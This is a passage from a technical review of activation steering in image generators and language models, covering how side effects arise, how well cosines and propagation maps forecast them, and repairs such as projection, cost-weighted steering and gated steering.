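Here z is the generator's input vector and s lists the attribute scores of the resulting face. Each column of N is the unit vector perpendicular to one attribute's boundary, so Nᵀz gives z's distance from each boundary. Λ is a diagonal matrix that multiplies each distance by that attribute's λ, the rate at which its score rises with distance.

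As in the cross-effect matrix, adding αnⱼ to z changes the score of attribute k by

Δsₖ = αλₖ(nₖ·nⱼ) = αλₖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two directions. The inner product equals the cosine because both vectors have a length of 1.

We can estimate λₖ without steering. The entries of z are independent with variance 1, so the score of attribute k has a standard deviation of λₖ over random faces. A step of α therefore changes attribute k by α cos θ standard deviations. If the age and gender directions have a cosine of 0.4, a step of 2 along the age direction makes a face 2 standard deviations older and 0.8 standard deviations more male.

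The model also links the angle to the faces the generator produces without steering. Over random faces, the covariance of two scores is λⱼλₖ cos θ. Dividing by their standard deviations leaves cos θ, so the cosine between two directions should equal the correlation between the two attributes. If the correlation is 0.4, unsteered faces that are 2 standard deviations older than average are also 0.8 standard deviations more male on average. Steering a face to be 2 standard deviations older should also make it 0.8 standard deviations more male.

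Shen and colleagues compared the two quantities in PGGAN, using the scores of 500,000 generated faces:

| Pair of attributes | Cosine between directions | Correlation between scores |
|---|---|---|
| Age and gender | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Age and eyeglasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gender and eyeglasses | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Gender and smile | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| Age and pose | −0.06 | −0.01 |

The cosines closely match the correlations but are slightly larger in magnitude, perhaps because random errors in the scores weaken the correlations. The attributes had similar correlations in the training photographs, so someone could have guessed PGGAN's main side effects from the photographs alone.

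Predictions from the cosines are also close to the side effects measured by re-scoring steered faces. If α was the same for every direction, the age direction should raise the gender score by 0.49 × 0.59 ≈ 0.29, where 0.59 is the gender direction's effect on the gender score. The measured change was 0.35. For the six cross-effects among age, gender and eyeglasses, the largest error is about 0.06.

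### Where the cosine fails

In StyleGAN's W space, the age and eyeglasses directions are nearly perpendicular, so the linear model predicts almost no side effect. Yet moving along the age direction raised the eyeglasses score by 0.20. Shen and colleagues explain that the age direction StyleGAN learned already includes eyeglasses. The angle only compares two vectors found by classifiers, not how the generated image changes when we add one of them.

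This also limits the obvious repair, which is to subtract the eyeglasses component from the age direction. There is almost nothing to subtract.

In language models, the angle between two directions depends on the layer where we measure it. *ORBIT* (2026) compared directions for different tones of writing at several layers and found that the same pair could be nearly perpendicular at one layer and strongly opposed at another. A cosine near zero at the layer where we add a direction is therefore weak evidence that steering won't change the other attribute, because later layers still process the added vector.

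The cosine between two directions is also the same in both orders, so it must get one sign wrong whenever the two steering effects in a pair have opposite signs. The signs were opposite in 18–26% of the pairs in which Ong and colleagues found two significant effects. The cosine could still get up to 87–91% of the signs right across those pairs, so it could be useful despite the asymmetry.

The cosine predicted the sizes of side effects poorly. Ong and colleagues tested it by setting aside one behavior at a time, fitting a straight line from cosine to side effect on the remaining pairs of behaviors, and predicting the missing row and column of the matrix. The cosine explained 6% of the variance in side effects in Gemma-3-4B, 1% in Gemma-3-12B and 19% in Qwen2.5-7B.

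They also tried five variants of the cosine, and the best explained 23% of the variance. It used whitening, which rescales the space so that activations vary about equally in every direction. Whitening raised the explained variance to 21–23% in the two Gemma models but lowered it to 16–17% in Qwen, so choosing which version to use required measuring the side effects first.

This test is slightly unfair to the linear model because a single line for all pairs ignores the differences in λₖ between behaviors. Ranking the directions by their effect on one behavior at a time avoids this problem, since λₖ is then the same for every direction. The raw cosine still predicted the rankings poorly, with rank correlations of 0.14–0.23 (1 would be a perfect ranking). *How Far Can You Steer?* similarly found a statistically significant but modest relation between cosines and measured cross-effects for seven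 behaviors in four models.

Some researchers check whether a steering direction is safe by measuring its cosine with the refusal direction, assuming that a perpendicular direction won't affect refusals. Ong and colleagues had too few directions to show that this cosine is unrelated to the effect on refusal, but their data rule out the moderate positive correlation that the check would need. The upper ends of the 95% confidence intervals for the correlation were between 0.06 and 0.19.

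### Why side effects can be asymmetric

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, gives a formula that doesn't assume symmetry. For a small step along a direction d, the change in a later feature j is approximately

Δuⱼ ≈ α ∇φⱼ(h)·d

where φⱼ(h) is the strength of feature j when the activation is h. The gradient ∇φⱼ(h) lists how sensitive the feature is to each entry of the activation. A side effect therefore depends on the steering direction of one attribute and the *sensitivity* of another. The cosine check uses the second attribute's steering direction in place of its sensitivity, and the two can point in quite different directions.

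An invented example with two-entry activations shows how the signs can differ:

| Behavior | Steering direction | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5) |
| Disclosing uncertainty | (0, 1) | (0.5, 1) |

At α = 1, each direction raises its own behavior by 1. Steering thoroughness changes disclosure of uncertainty by (1, 0)·(0.5, 1) = 0.5, and steering disclosure of uncertainty changes thoroughness by (0, 1)·(1, −0.5) = −0.5. These signs match the ones Ong and colleagues measured for these behaviors in Gemma-3-4B. The cosine between the two steering directions is 0, so the linear model would predict no side effect in either case.

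### Forecasting with a propagation map

Ong and colleagues built a forecast on the same distinction. They used one vector for steering a behavior and another for reading it, and estimated how the added vector changes on its way through the model:

1. Generate ordinary answers without steering, 1,288 for each Gemma model and 2,039 for Qwen. Record the activations at the layer where steering will take place and at a readout layer four or five layers later. In Gemma-3-4B, these are layers 16 and 20.
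2. Have the judge score every answer for all 67 behaviors.
3. For each behavior j, train a linear probe rⱼ that predicts the judge's score from the activation at the readout layer.
4. Use ridge regression to learn a matrix W that predicts the activation at the readout layer from the activation at the steering layer. Ong and colleagues call this the propagation map.
5. Multiply the steering direction vᵢ by W to estimate the change it will cause at the readout layer.
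6. Take the inner product of this change with each probe.

The predicted side effect of steering behavior i on behavior j is

M̂ᵢⱼ = ⟨Wvᵢ, rⱼ⟩

A positive value predicts that behavior j will increase, a negative value predicts that it will decrease, and a larger magnitude predicts a larger change. The reverse forecast, ⟨Wvⱼ, rᵢ⟩, can have the opposite sign because it uses a different steering direction and a different probe.

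Step 5 works if the layers in between are roughly linear. If the later activation is approximately Wh plus a constant, then replacing h with h + αv changes the later activation by approximately αWv. On ordinary text that was not used to fit W, this map explained 88% of the variance in the later activations of Gemma-3-4B, 92% in Gemma-3-12B and 52% in Qwen.

These figures don't guarantee that W will work for steering. A regression on ordinary text captures which activations tend to occur together, while steering changes one component and leaves the others unchanged. In all three models, the ridge penalty that gave the best forecasts was also stronger than the one that best reconstructed the activations, so choosing the penalty by reconstruction accuracy would have given worse forecasts.

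The method needs 60 to 100 times fewer answers than the full matrix. It can also predict effects on a behavior that nobody has managed to steer, because it needs only a probe for that behavior.

### How good the forecasts are

Ong and colleagues tested the method on new directions and new behaviors. For a new direction, they set aside one row of the matrix and predicted how that direction would affect each behavior. For a new behavior, they set aside one column and predicted how each direction would affect it. They chose the ridge penalty using only the remaining behaviors. The table shows the average rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects:

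| Method | Gemma-3-4B, new direction | Gemma-3-12B, new direction | Qwen, new direction | Gemma-3-4B, new behavior | Gemma-3-12B, new behavior | Qwen, new behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the judge's rubrics | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 | – | – | – |
| Raw cosine | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Whitened cosine | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Probe without the map, ⟨vᵢ, rⱼ⟩ | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
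| **Propagation map, ⟨Wvᵢ, rⱼ⟩** | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Average measured effect on each behavior | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Probe on the actual change after steering | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Side effects of the most similar behavior | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Reliability ceiling | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

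The propagation map was significantly better than the raw cosine in five of the six tests and better than the whitened cosine in four. It also outperformed the probe without the map in every test, so estimating how the vector changes between layers helps.

The reliability ceiling is the correlation we would expect from a perfect forecast, given the noise in the measured matrix. The propagation map reached only 34–44% of this ceiling, so it misses most of what could be predicted about the side effects.

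The probes seem to be the weak part. When Ong and colleagues steered the model and applied the probes to the actual change in activations, the results were significantly better than the forecast in only one of the six tests, so a perfect map would add little. When they refitted the probes to the measured side effects of other directions, the correlation for new directions rose to 0.65–0.70. The original probes had learned from ordinary text, and steering can produce activations unlike any found there.

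The table also makes the predictions look somewhat better than they are, because it leaves out behaviors that the probes couldn't recognize reliably in unsteered answers. It includes 42 of the 67 behaviors for Gemma-3-4B, 37 for Gemma-3-12B and 46 for Qwen. Over all 67, the propagation map's correlations were 0.16–0.30. For new directions in Gemma-3-4B, the map did slightly worse than simply predicting the average measured effect on each behavior (0.22 compared with 0.26).

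Anyone who already has a cross-effect matrix for the model can predict a new behavior's side effects better by copying those of the most similar measured behavior. This method beat the propagation map significantly in four of the six tests. Combining the two methods improved the result further, for example from 0.52 to 0.55 for new directions in Gemma-3-12B.

### Predicting the sign and the size

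A developer may mainly want to know whether steering will increase or decrease a behavior. Ong and colleagues tested this on the 10% of side effects with the largest predicted sizes. The forecast was right about the increase or decrease for 68% of them in Gemma-3-4B, 78% in Gemma-3-12B and 71% in Qwen, compared with 50–58% for always guessing whichever was more common.

The paper's abstract describes this as substantially more accurate than simple baselines, but the raw cosine did almost as well, at 66%, 75% and 67%. The difference wasn't statistically significant in any model. The propagation map clearly covers more behaviors, since the cosine can only be used for behaviors that have a working steering direction.

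The size of a side effect depends more on which behavior is measured than on which direction is used for steering. The measured behavior explained 34–49% of the variance in size, while the steering direction explained 5–15%. Some behaviors change whatever we steer. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, six of the nine strongest side effects were changes in initiative or in giving examples.

A behavior's average sensitivity to other directions predicts large side effects better than the propagation map does. For each direction, Ong and colleagues took the five behaviors that each method ranked highest and counted how many had side effects among the largest tenth in the matrix. The share was 42–54% for average sensitivity and 25–34% for the propagation map. However, measuring average sensitivity requires steering the model in other directions, so it isn't available for an untested model.

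### Choosing between directions

When there are several directions to choose from, it is useful to predict which will have the smallest side effects overall. Ong and colleagues found that the length of Wv, the predicted change at the readout layer, had a rank correlation of 0.51–0.79 with a direction's total side effects. Part of this correlation came from differences in steering strength. After they adjusted for strength, the correlations were 0.27 (not significant) in Gemma-3-4B, 0.60 in Gemma-3-12B and 0.56 in Qwen. The adjustment may also remove some of the real effect, because they had set each direction's strength according to how strongly they could steer with it before the text degraded.

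Sparse autoencoders offer a much larger choice, with thousands of candidate features. Duan tested whether statistics computed before steering could identify the cleaner ones, using 300 features in each of four language models. One outcome was collateral spread, the number of later features that changed noticeably. The other was stability, or how consistently steering changed the model's next-token predictions across texts.

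The forecasts of collateral spread had rank correlations of 0.38–0.63 with the measured values. The most informative single statistic varied between models, so a rule learned from one model may fail in another. In GPT-2-small it was crowding, which measures how closely a feature's direction aligns with those of its nearest neighbors. In Llama-3.1-8B it was the size of the feature's direct effect on the next-token scores.

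Duan then compared features that the forecast rated as clean with features that it rated as messy, using new texts. These are the differences in collateral spread per unit of effect on the output, and in stability:

| Model | Collateral spread of "clean" features | More stable? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 13% lower | Yes |
| Pythia-70M | No significant difference | Yes |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4% lower | No significant difference |
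| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% lower | No significant difference |

Screening helped in every model, but it improved both outcomes in only one. Each group had only 25–32 features. The study measured side effects as changes in other features inside the model, so steering with a feature that had few measured side effects could still change the text in ways that matter to a user.

### Using a forecast to choose tests

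The propagation map is most reliable about the large side effects it finds. Among side effects that were in the largest tenth by both prediction and measurement, it predicted the correct sign for 90–97%. But these made up only 18–23% of the largest measured tenth, compared with about 10% for a tenth of the matrix picked at random. A developer who tested only the tenth with the largest predicted sizes would have missed around four-fifths of the largest changes.

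Even when Ong and colleagues flagged half of the matrix, they found only 62–69% of the large side effects, compared with 50% for a random half. A low forecast is therefore poor evidence that a behavior will stay the same. Showing that it stays the same still requires an equivalence test on steered outputs.

Researchers can use a forecast to decide which behaviors to test first, or which of several directions to try, but it can't replace the test. Behaviors that are known to be sensitive, or that would cause harm if they changed, should be tested regardless of the forecast.

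## Reducing side effects and testing the repair

When steering one attribute also changes another, the simplest repair is projection, which subtracts the part of the steering direction that points along the other attribute's direction. Projection needs only the two directions, unlike retraining on balanced examples.

### Projection

Let n₁ be the unit vector for the target and n₂ the unit vector for the attribute to protect. Shen and colleagues steer along

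n₁ − (n₁·n₂)n₂

Take n₁ = (1, 0) and n₂ = (0.6, 0.8), whose inner product is 0.6. The new direction is

(1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48)

Its inner product with n₂ is 0.64 × 0.6 − 0.48 × 0.8 = 0, so if the boundaries are flat, moving along it does not change attribute 2.

After the repair, moving attribute 1 as far as before takes a larger coefficient. The new vector has a length of 0.8, and scaling it back to length 1 gives (0.8, −0.6). One unit of this direction moves attribute 1 by 0.8 instead of 1, so the coefficient must be 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as large. In general the factor is 1/√(1 − c²), where c is the cosine between the original directions. It is only 1.15 for age and gender in PGGAN, where c = 0.49, but 2.3 when c = 0.9.

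Projection can also create a side effect. Suppose a third attribute has the direction (0, 1). The original n₁ doesn't affect it, but the repaired direction lowers it by 0.6 per unit, or by 0.75 at the larger coefficient. So researchers need to remeasure every off-target attribute after a repair, including those that were fine before.

Protecting several attributes requires subtracting the projection onto the plane or space that their directions span. In PGGAN, the eyeglasses direction has a cosine of 0.38 with age and 0.52 with gender, and the age and gender directions also overlap with each other. Subtracting the two projections separately would remove too much and leave an inner product of −0.25 with age, so adding eyeglasses would make faces younger. Subtracting the projection onto the plane brings both inner products to zero, and the coefficient has to rise by a factor of only 1.19.

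Shen and colleagues show a PGGAN face that became male as it aged with the original direction but stayed female with the projected one. They also added eyeglasses while holding age and gender fixed, although in one picture the hair blended into the background. They support these results only with example pictures. They re-scored 2,000 faces only for the original directions, so they didn't measure how much gender change remained after projection or whether aging became weaker. Doubinsky and colleagues scored a projected direction and found a smaller side effect on gender.

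In StyleGAN's Z space, projection also separated eyeglasses from age in an example, but in W space there is almost no overlap to remove.

### Comparing at equal target effect

A repair can seem to work just because it weakens the steering. If the responses are linear, halving the length of v halves every side effect at a given α, but it also halves the target effect, just as halving α would.

Dividing the side effect by the target effect corrects for this only when both grow in proportion to α. Suppose the target effect is α and the side effect is α². At α = 1, the original direction has a target effect of 1 and a side effect of 1. A direction half as long has a target effect of 0.5 and a side effect of 0.25, so its halved ratio makes it look twice as selective. But the original direction has the same two effects at α = 0.5.

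To compare the two directions fairly, the researcher needs to test each at several coefficients, plot the side effect against the target effect, and compare the curves at the same target effect. Yang and colleagues plot such curves for this reason, and criticize an earlier benchmark for testing each method at a single strength. It is also safer to choose the matching coefficients on one set of inputs and measure the side effects on another.

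Some methods never reach the desired target effect, so their low side effects mean little. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in one experiment on Gemma-2-9B, plain addition lowered benchmark performance by 10–20% when it produced the target behavior 30–40% of the time. A method that rotates activations within a fixed plane preserved performance but produced the behavior less than 10% of the time.

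### Perpendicular directions that still interfere

In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) tested whether making directions perpendicular separates the Big Five personality traits in language models. They learned a direction for each trait, then adjusted all five together until every pair was exactly perpendicular. GPT-4o-mini rated the steered models' answers to interview questions from 1 to 5 for each trait.

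These are the results for Llama-3-8B. Each number is the score with positive steering minus the score with negative steering:

| Trait steered | Target, original | Largest side effect, original | Target, perpendicular | Largest side effect, perpendicular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | −3.5 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | −3.0 (neuroticism) |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | −2.9 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | 2.6 (agreeableness) |
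| Extraversion | 3.0 | −3.1 (neuroticism) | 3.0 | −2.5 (neuroticism) |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | 2.8 (conscientiousness) | 3.7 | −3.1 (neuroticism) |
| Neuroticism | 3.1 | −3.1 (agreeableness) | 3.2 | −3.1 (agreeableness) |

The repair reduced side effects slightly. The largest side effect averaged 1.00 times the target effect in absolute value before the repair and 0.91 times afterward. Excluding neuroticism, which barely responded to its own direction, the ratio in a Mistral model fell from 1.05 to 0.87. Steering along one of the perpendicular directions still changed another trait almost as much as the target trait.

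The target effect persisted after the repair, but fluency seems to have fallen. When Llama was steered toward extraversion, its fluency score was 4.9 with the original direction and 3.8 after a mild version of the repair. The 4.9 comes from an earlier study, so other differences between the experiments may explain part of the gap. Bhandari and colleagues measured only the five traits and fluency, so the repair's effect on refusals or factual accuracy is unknown.

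Other work also finds that removing the overlap does little for selectivity. *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* reports that Big Five directions were already nearly perpendicular in three model families, and that removing the remaining overlap hardly changed behavior. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found much more overlap, with a cosine of 0.68 between extraversion and openness. In that paper, strict projection caused a substantial drop in the target effect, a drop that the 2026 study didn't find. In the linear model, restoring the target effect at a cosine of 0.68 would take only 1.37 times the coefficient.

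#### Why perpendicular directions are not enough

One reason is that many different vectors can produce the same behavior. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) added random perpendicular vectors to directions for formality, politeness and sentiment. With ten random vectors per trait, steering changed by at most 0.16 standard deviations on average, which is negligible by the study's standard. If the original direction and the random vector both have length 1, their sum points 45 degrees away from the original. The angle between two steering directions is therefore partly arbitrary, because we can change it with almost no effect on what either direction does.

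Projection also removes the wrong vector: the second attribute's steering direction instead of its sensitivity. In the earlier invented example, the steering directions for thoroughness, (1, 0), and disclosing uncertainty, (0, 1), are already perpendicular, so projection leaves the side effect in place. Projecting out disclosure's sensitivity, (0.5, 1), instead gives

(1, 0) − (0.5/1.25) × (0.5, 1) = (0.8, −0.4)

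This direction leaves disclosure unchanged. It still raises thoroughness by 1, because thoroughness has a sensitivity of (1, −0.5). In a real model, the sensitivities have to be estimated and vary with the text, so the correction would only be approximate.

The model may also have learned that some traits go together, as Bhandari and colleagues suggest. The judge could add to the effect if it treats a warm answer as evidence of both agreeableness and emotional stability.

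Perpendicular directions may still help when someone adds several at once. Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) use them in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* to reduce interference between personality directions. Such interference is a different problem from the side effects of a single direction.

### Weighting changes by their collateral cost

Projection protects only the attributes on a list. Nguyen and colleagues try to protect the rest as well, by giving every possible change to an activation a cost. For an activation h and a target direction d, they look for the steered activation x that minimizes

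(x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h)

while d·x equals a chosen value and x keeps the length of h. Fixing d·x fixes how closely the activation aligns with the target.

The matrix Σ determines how heavily a change in each direction is penalized. If f is the direction of some other feature, steering changes that feature by f·(x − h). Averaging the square of this change over all features gives the formula above, with Σ as the average of ffᵀ. Nobody can list all the features, so Nguyen and colleagues instead use the average of hhᵀ over 100,000 tokens of ordinary web text, after scaling each activation to length 1. This penalizes changes more in directions where ordinary activations are large.

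For a two-dimensional example, suppose Σ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The target score is the sum of the vector's two entries, and we want to raise it by 2. Plain addition along (1, 1) raises each entry by 1, which gives a penalty of 4 × 1² + 1 × 1² = 5.

The best change (p, q) minimizes 4p² + q² while keeping p + q = 2. At the minimum, a small increase in either entry raises 4p² + q² at the same rate, so 8p = 2q. This gives p = 0.4 and q = 1.6, so 4p² + q² = 4 × 0.16 + 2.56 = 3.2. The target score rises by as much as before, but 4p² + q² is 36% lower. The example omits the condition on length because in two dimensions at most two points can meet both conditions, which leaves almost nothing to optimize.

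Without that condition, the best change is proportional to Σ⁻¹d, which favors directions in which activations vary little. Variance-adjusted classifier directions also favor these, and they often detect an attribute well but steer it poorly. Changing activations along a direction may cause few side effects because the model hardly uses that direction, and then the change won't affect the target much either. Two changes equally aligned with d can therefore have different effects on the target in the output.

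#### What the tests found

Nguyen and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-14B at many strengths, with plain addition and with their own method. On each of six benchmarks, the correlation between collateral cost and accuracy was below −0.9. This supports the choice of Σ less strongly than it seems to, because stronger steering lowers accuracy and raises the collateral cost under almost any weighting. The plain distance between x and h might correlate with accuracy nearly as well.

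At the same rate of steering success, the method's accuracy was up to 20% higher than that of plain addition, so weaker steering can't explain the advantage.

But norm-preserving rotation, which doesn't use Σ, did about as well. Averaged over steering strengths, its success rate was within 2.1 percentage points of the new method's in all four models, and its accuracy was within about 0.3 points. Unlike plain addition, both methods also moved an activation less if it was nearly perpendicular to d. Most of their advantage over addition probably comes from these shared features rather than from Σ. To save time, Nguyen and colleagues took only one optimization step from the rotated activation, which may be why the two methods performed similarly.

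The method slowed text generation by 0.9–4.0% compared with no steering. The side-effect tests covered perplexity and benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, truthfulness and mathematics, with 100 questions per benchmark. They didn't cover social bias or behaviors similar to the one being steered.

#### Removing or replacing a concept

Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, also look for the smallest change that achieves a goal, but their goal is to remove a concept or replace it with another. The usual way to remove a concept is to subtract the activation's component along the difference of means. They prove that this disturbs the activations as little as possible if the activations average zero and their components are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The proof covers all methods that multiply activations by a matrix, add a constant, and remove the linear relation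 between activations and concept.

Real activations don't meet these conditions. Suppose the concept affects only the first of two entries, both entries have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6. Setting the first entry to zero removes the concept and moves the activations by a mean squared distance of 1. Replacing the first entry with 0.6 times the second also removes the concept, but moves them by only 0.64, because it keeps the part of the first entry that is predictable from the second.

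MidSteer extends this approach to replacing one concept with another while leaving other inputs alone. Gaintseva and colleagues report more reliable replacement and fewer side effects than with plain steering, in both language and image models. Their mathematical guarantee covers only distances between activations, so a small change in activations could still affect an attribute that matters.

### Choosing a vector by its measured effects

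The methods above decide what to protect from the activations at the steering layer. In 2024, Chalnev and colleagues instead chose vectors by what they did to the generated text:

1. Generate text with a steering vector and without it.
2. Feed both sets of text through the unsteered model, and use a sparse autoencoder to convert the activations into the strengths of 16,384 features.
3. Average each feature's strength over each set of text and subtract the unsteered average from the steered one.

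Steering with the vector that represents a feature doesn't necessarily make the model produce that feature. For example, one feature responded to month names that follow a day, as in "1st of January", but steering with its vector made the model write the digits of years.

Chalnev and colleagues measured the effects of 50,000 vectors and fitted a linear formula, ŷ = xM + b, which predicts the list of effects ŷ from a vector x. To target feature j, they used

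s = Mⱼ/|Mⱼ| − Mb/|Mb|

and scaled the result to length 1. Mⱼ is the column of M for feature j, and moving along it raises the predicted strength of that feature fastest. The list b contains the effects that the formula predicts whatever the direction of x. Subtracting the second term counteracts these shared effects. But the formula has no term for side effects specific to the target. If the direction that adds mentions of London also adds mentions of fashion, it can keep both.

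To test the vectors, they steered Gemma-2-2B toward nine topics and multiplied a judge's score for the topic by its score for coherence. The average at each method's best coefficient was 0.36 for the targeted vectors, 0.22 for difference of means and 0.13 for the features' own vectors. Some of the targeted vectors' lead comes from the London topic, where difference of means failed completely. Without it, the averages are 0.34 for the targeted vectors and 0.24 for difference of means. In a larger model, difference of means was sometimes better.

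The targeted vectors didn't appear to weaken the target effect, since they usually achieved a better combination of topic and coherence. But each method used its own best coefficient, so the scores don't show which method had smaller side effects at the same target effect. The texts were also only 32 tokens long and all continued the prompt "I think". The judge scored coherence but no specific off-target attribute, such as sentiment, so the test can't show whether the targeted vectors changed such attributes less.

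### Varying the strength by token

If steering is needed only for some text, it can do less harm by switching off elsewhere. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, multiply the added vector by a gate g(h), a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the current activation:

h′ = h + g(h)αv

If αv has a length of 8, a gate of 0.05 adds a vector of length 0.4 and a gate of 0.9 adds one of length 7.2.

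To reduce toxic language, they learned v from 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. The gate at each layer is a classifier that distinguishes the toxic sentences from 32 additional neutral sentences. It outputs the estimated probability that the activation comes from toxic text. With so few examples, a classifier could separate the two sets by chance, so they first reduced the activations to five principal components.

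The table gives toxicity scores for text that the models wrote in response to prompts designed to provoke toxic language. Every method used the strength that reduced toxicity most while raising perplexity on Wikipedia by at most 5% and lowering accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by at most 3%:

| Model | No steering | Difference of means | Difference of means with a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
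| Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) | 25.5% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 18.5% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 29.4% | 14.2% | 9.8% |

This comparison shows which method has the larger target effect for the same permitted side effects. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also varied the strength and found that, at any given level of toxicity, the gated versions had lower perplexity and higher MMLU accuracy. At the same strength, gated steering left the text slightly more toxic than full steering did, so it needs a larger α for the same reduction.

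They also tested the gate on an image generator, which they steered to blur pictures of bananas and five other subjects. Without the gate, steering blurred related and unrelated pictures equally. With it, the unrelated pictures changed much less. But the gate usually couldn't confine the blur to the part of a picture that showed the subject.

A gate doesn't separate the target attribute from others where steering is active. When the researchers steered a language model away from bananas, the gated version continued a story about an old man normally, while the ungated version switched to computer code. But on a prompt about a monkey eating bananas, the gated version avoided bananas and produced nonsense about text files.

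The toxicity comparison measured perplexity and general knowledge, which are unlikely to reveal changes in attributes close to toxicity. A gate trained on 32 toxic sentences might also open for a news report about abuse or a question about a slur. Testing the repair therefore requires harmless text on the same subjects, to check that the model still answers accurately and doesn't avoid the topic.
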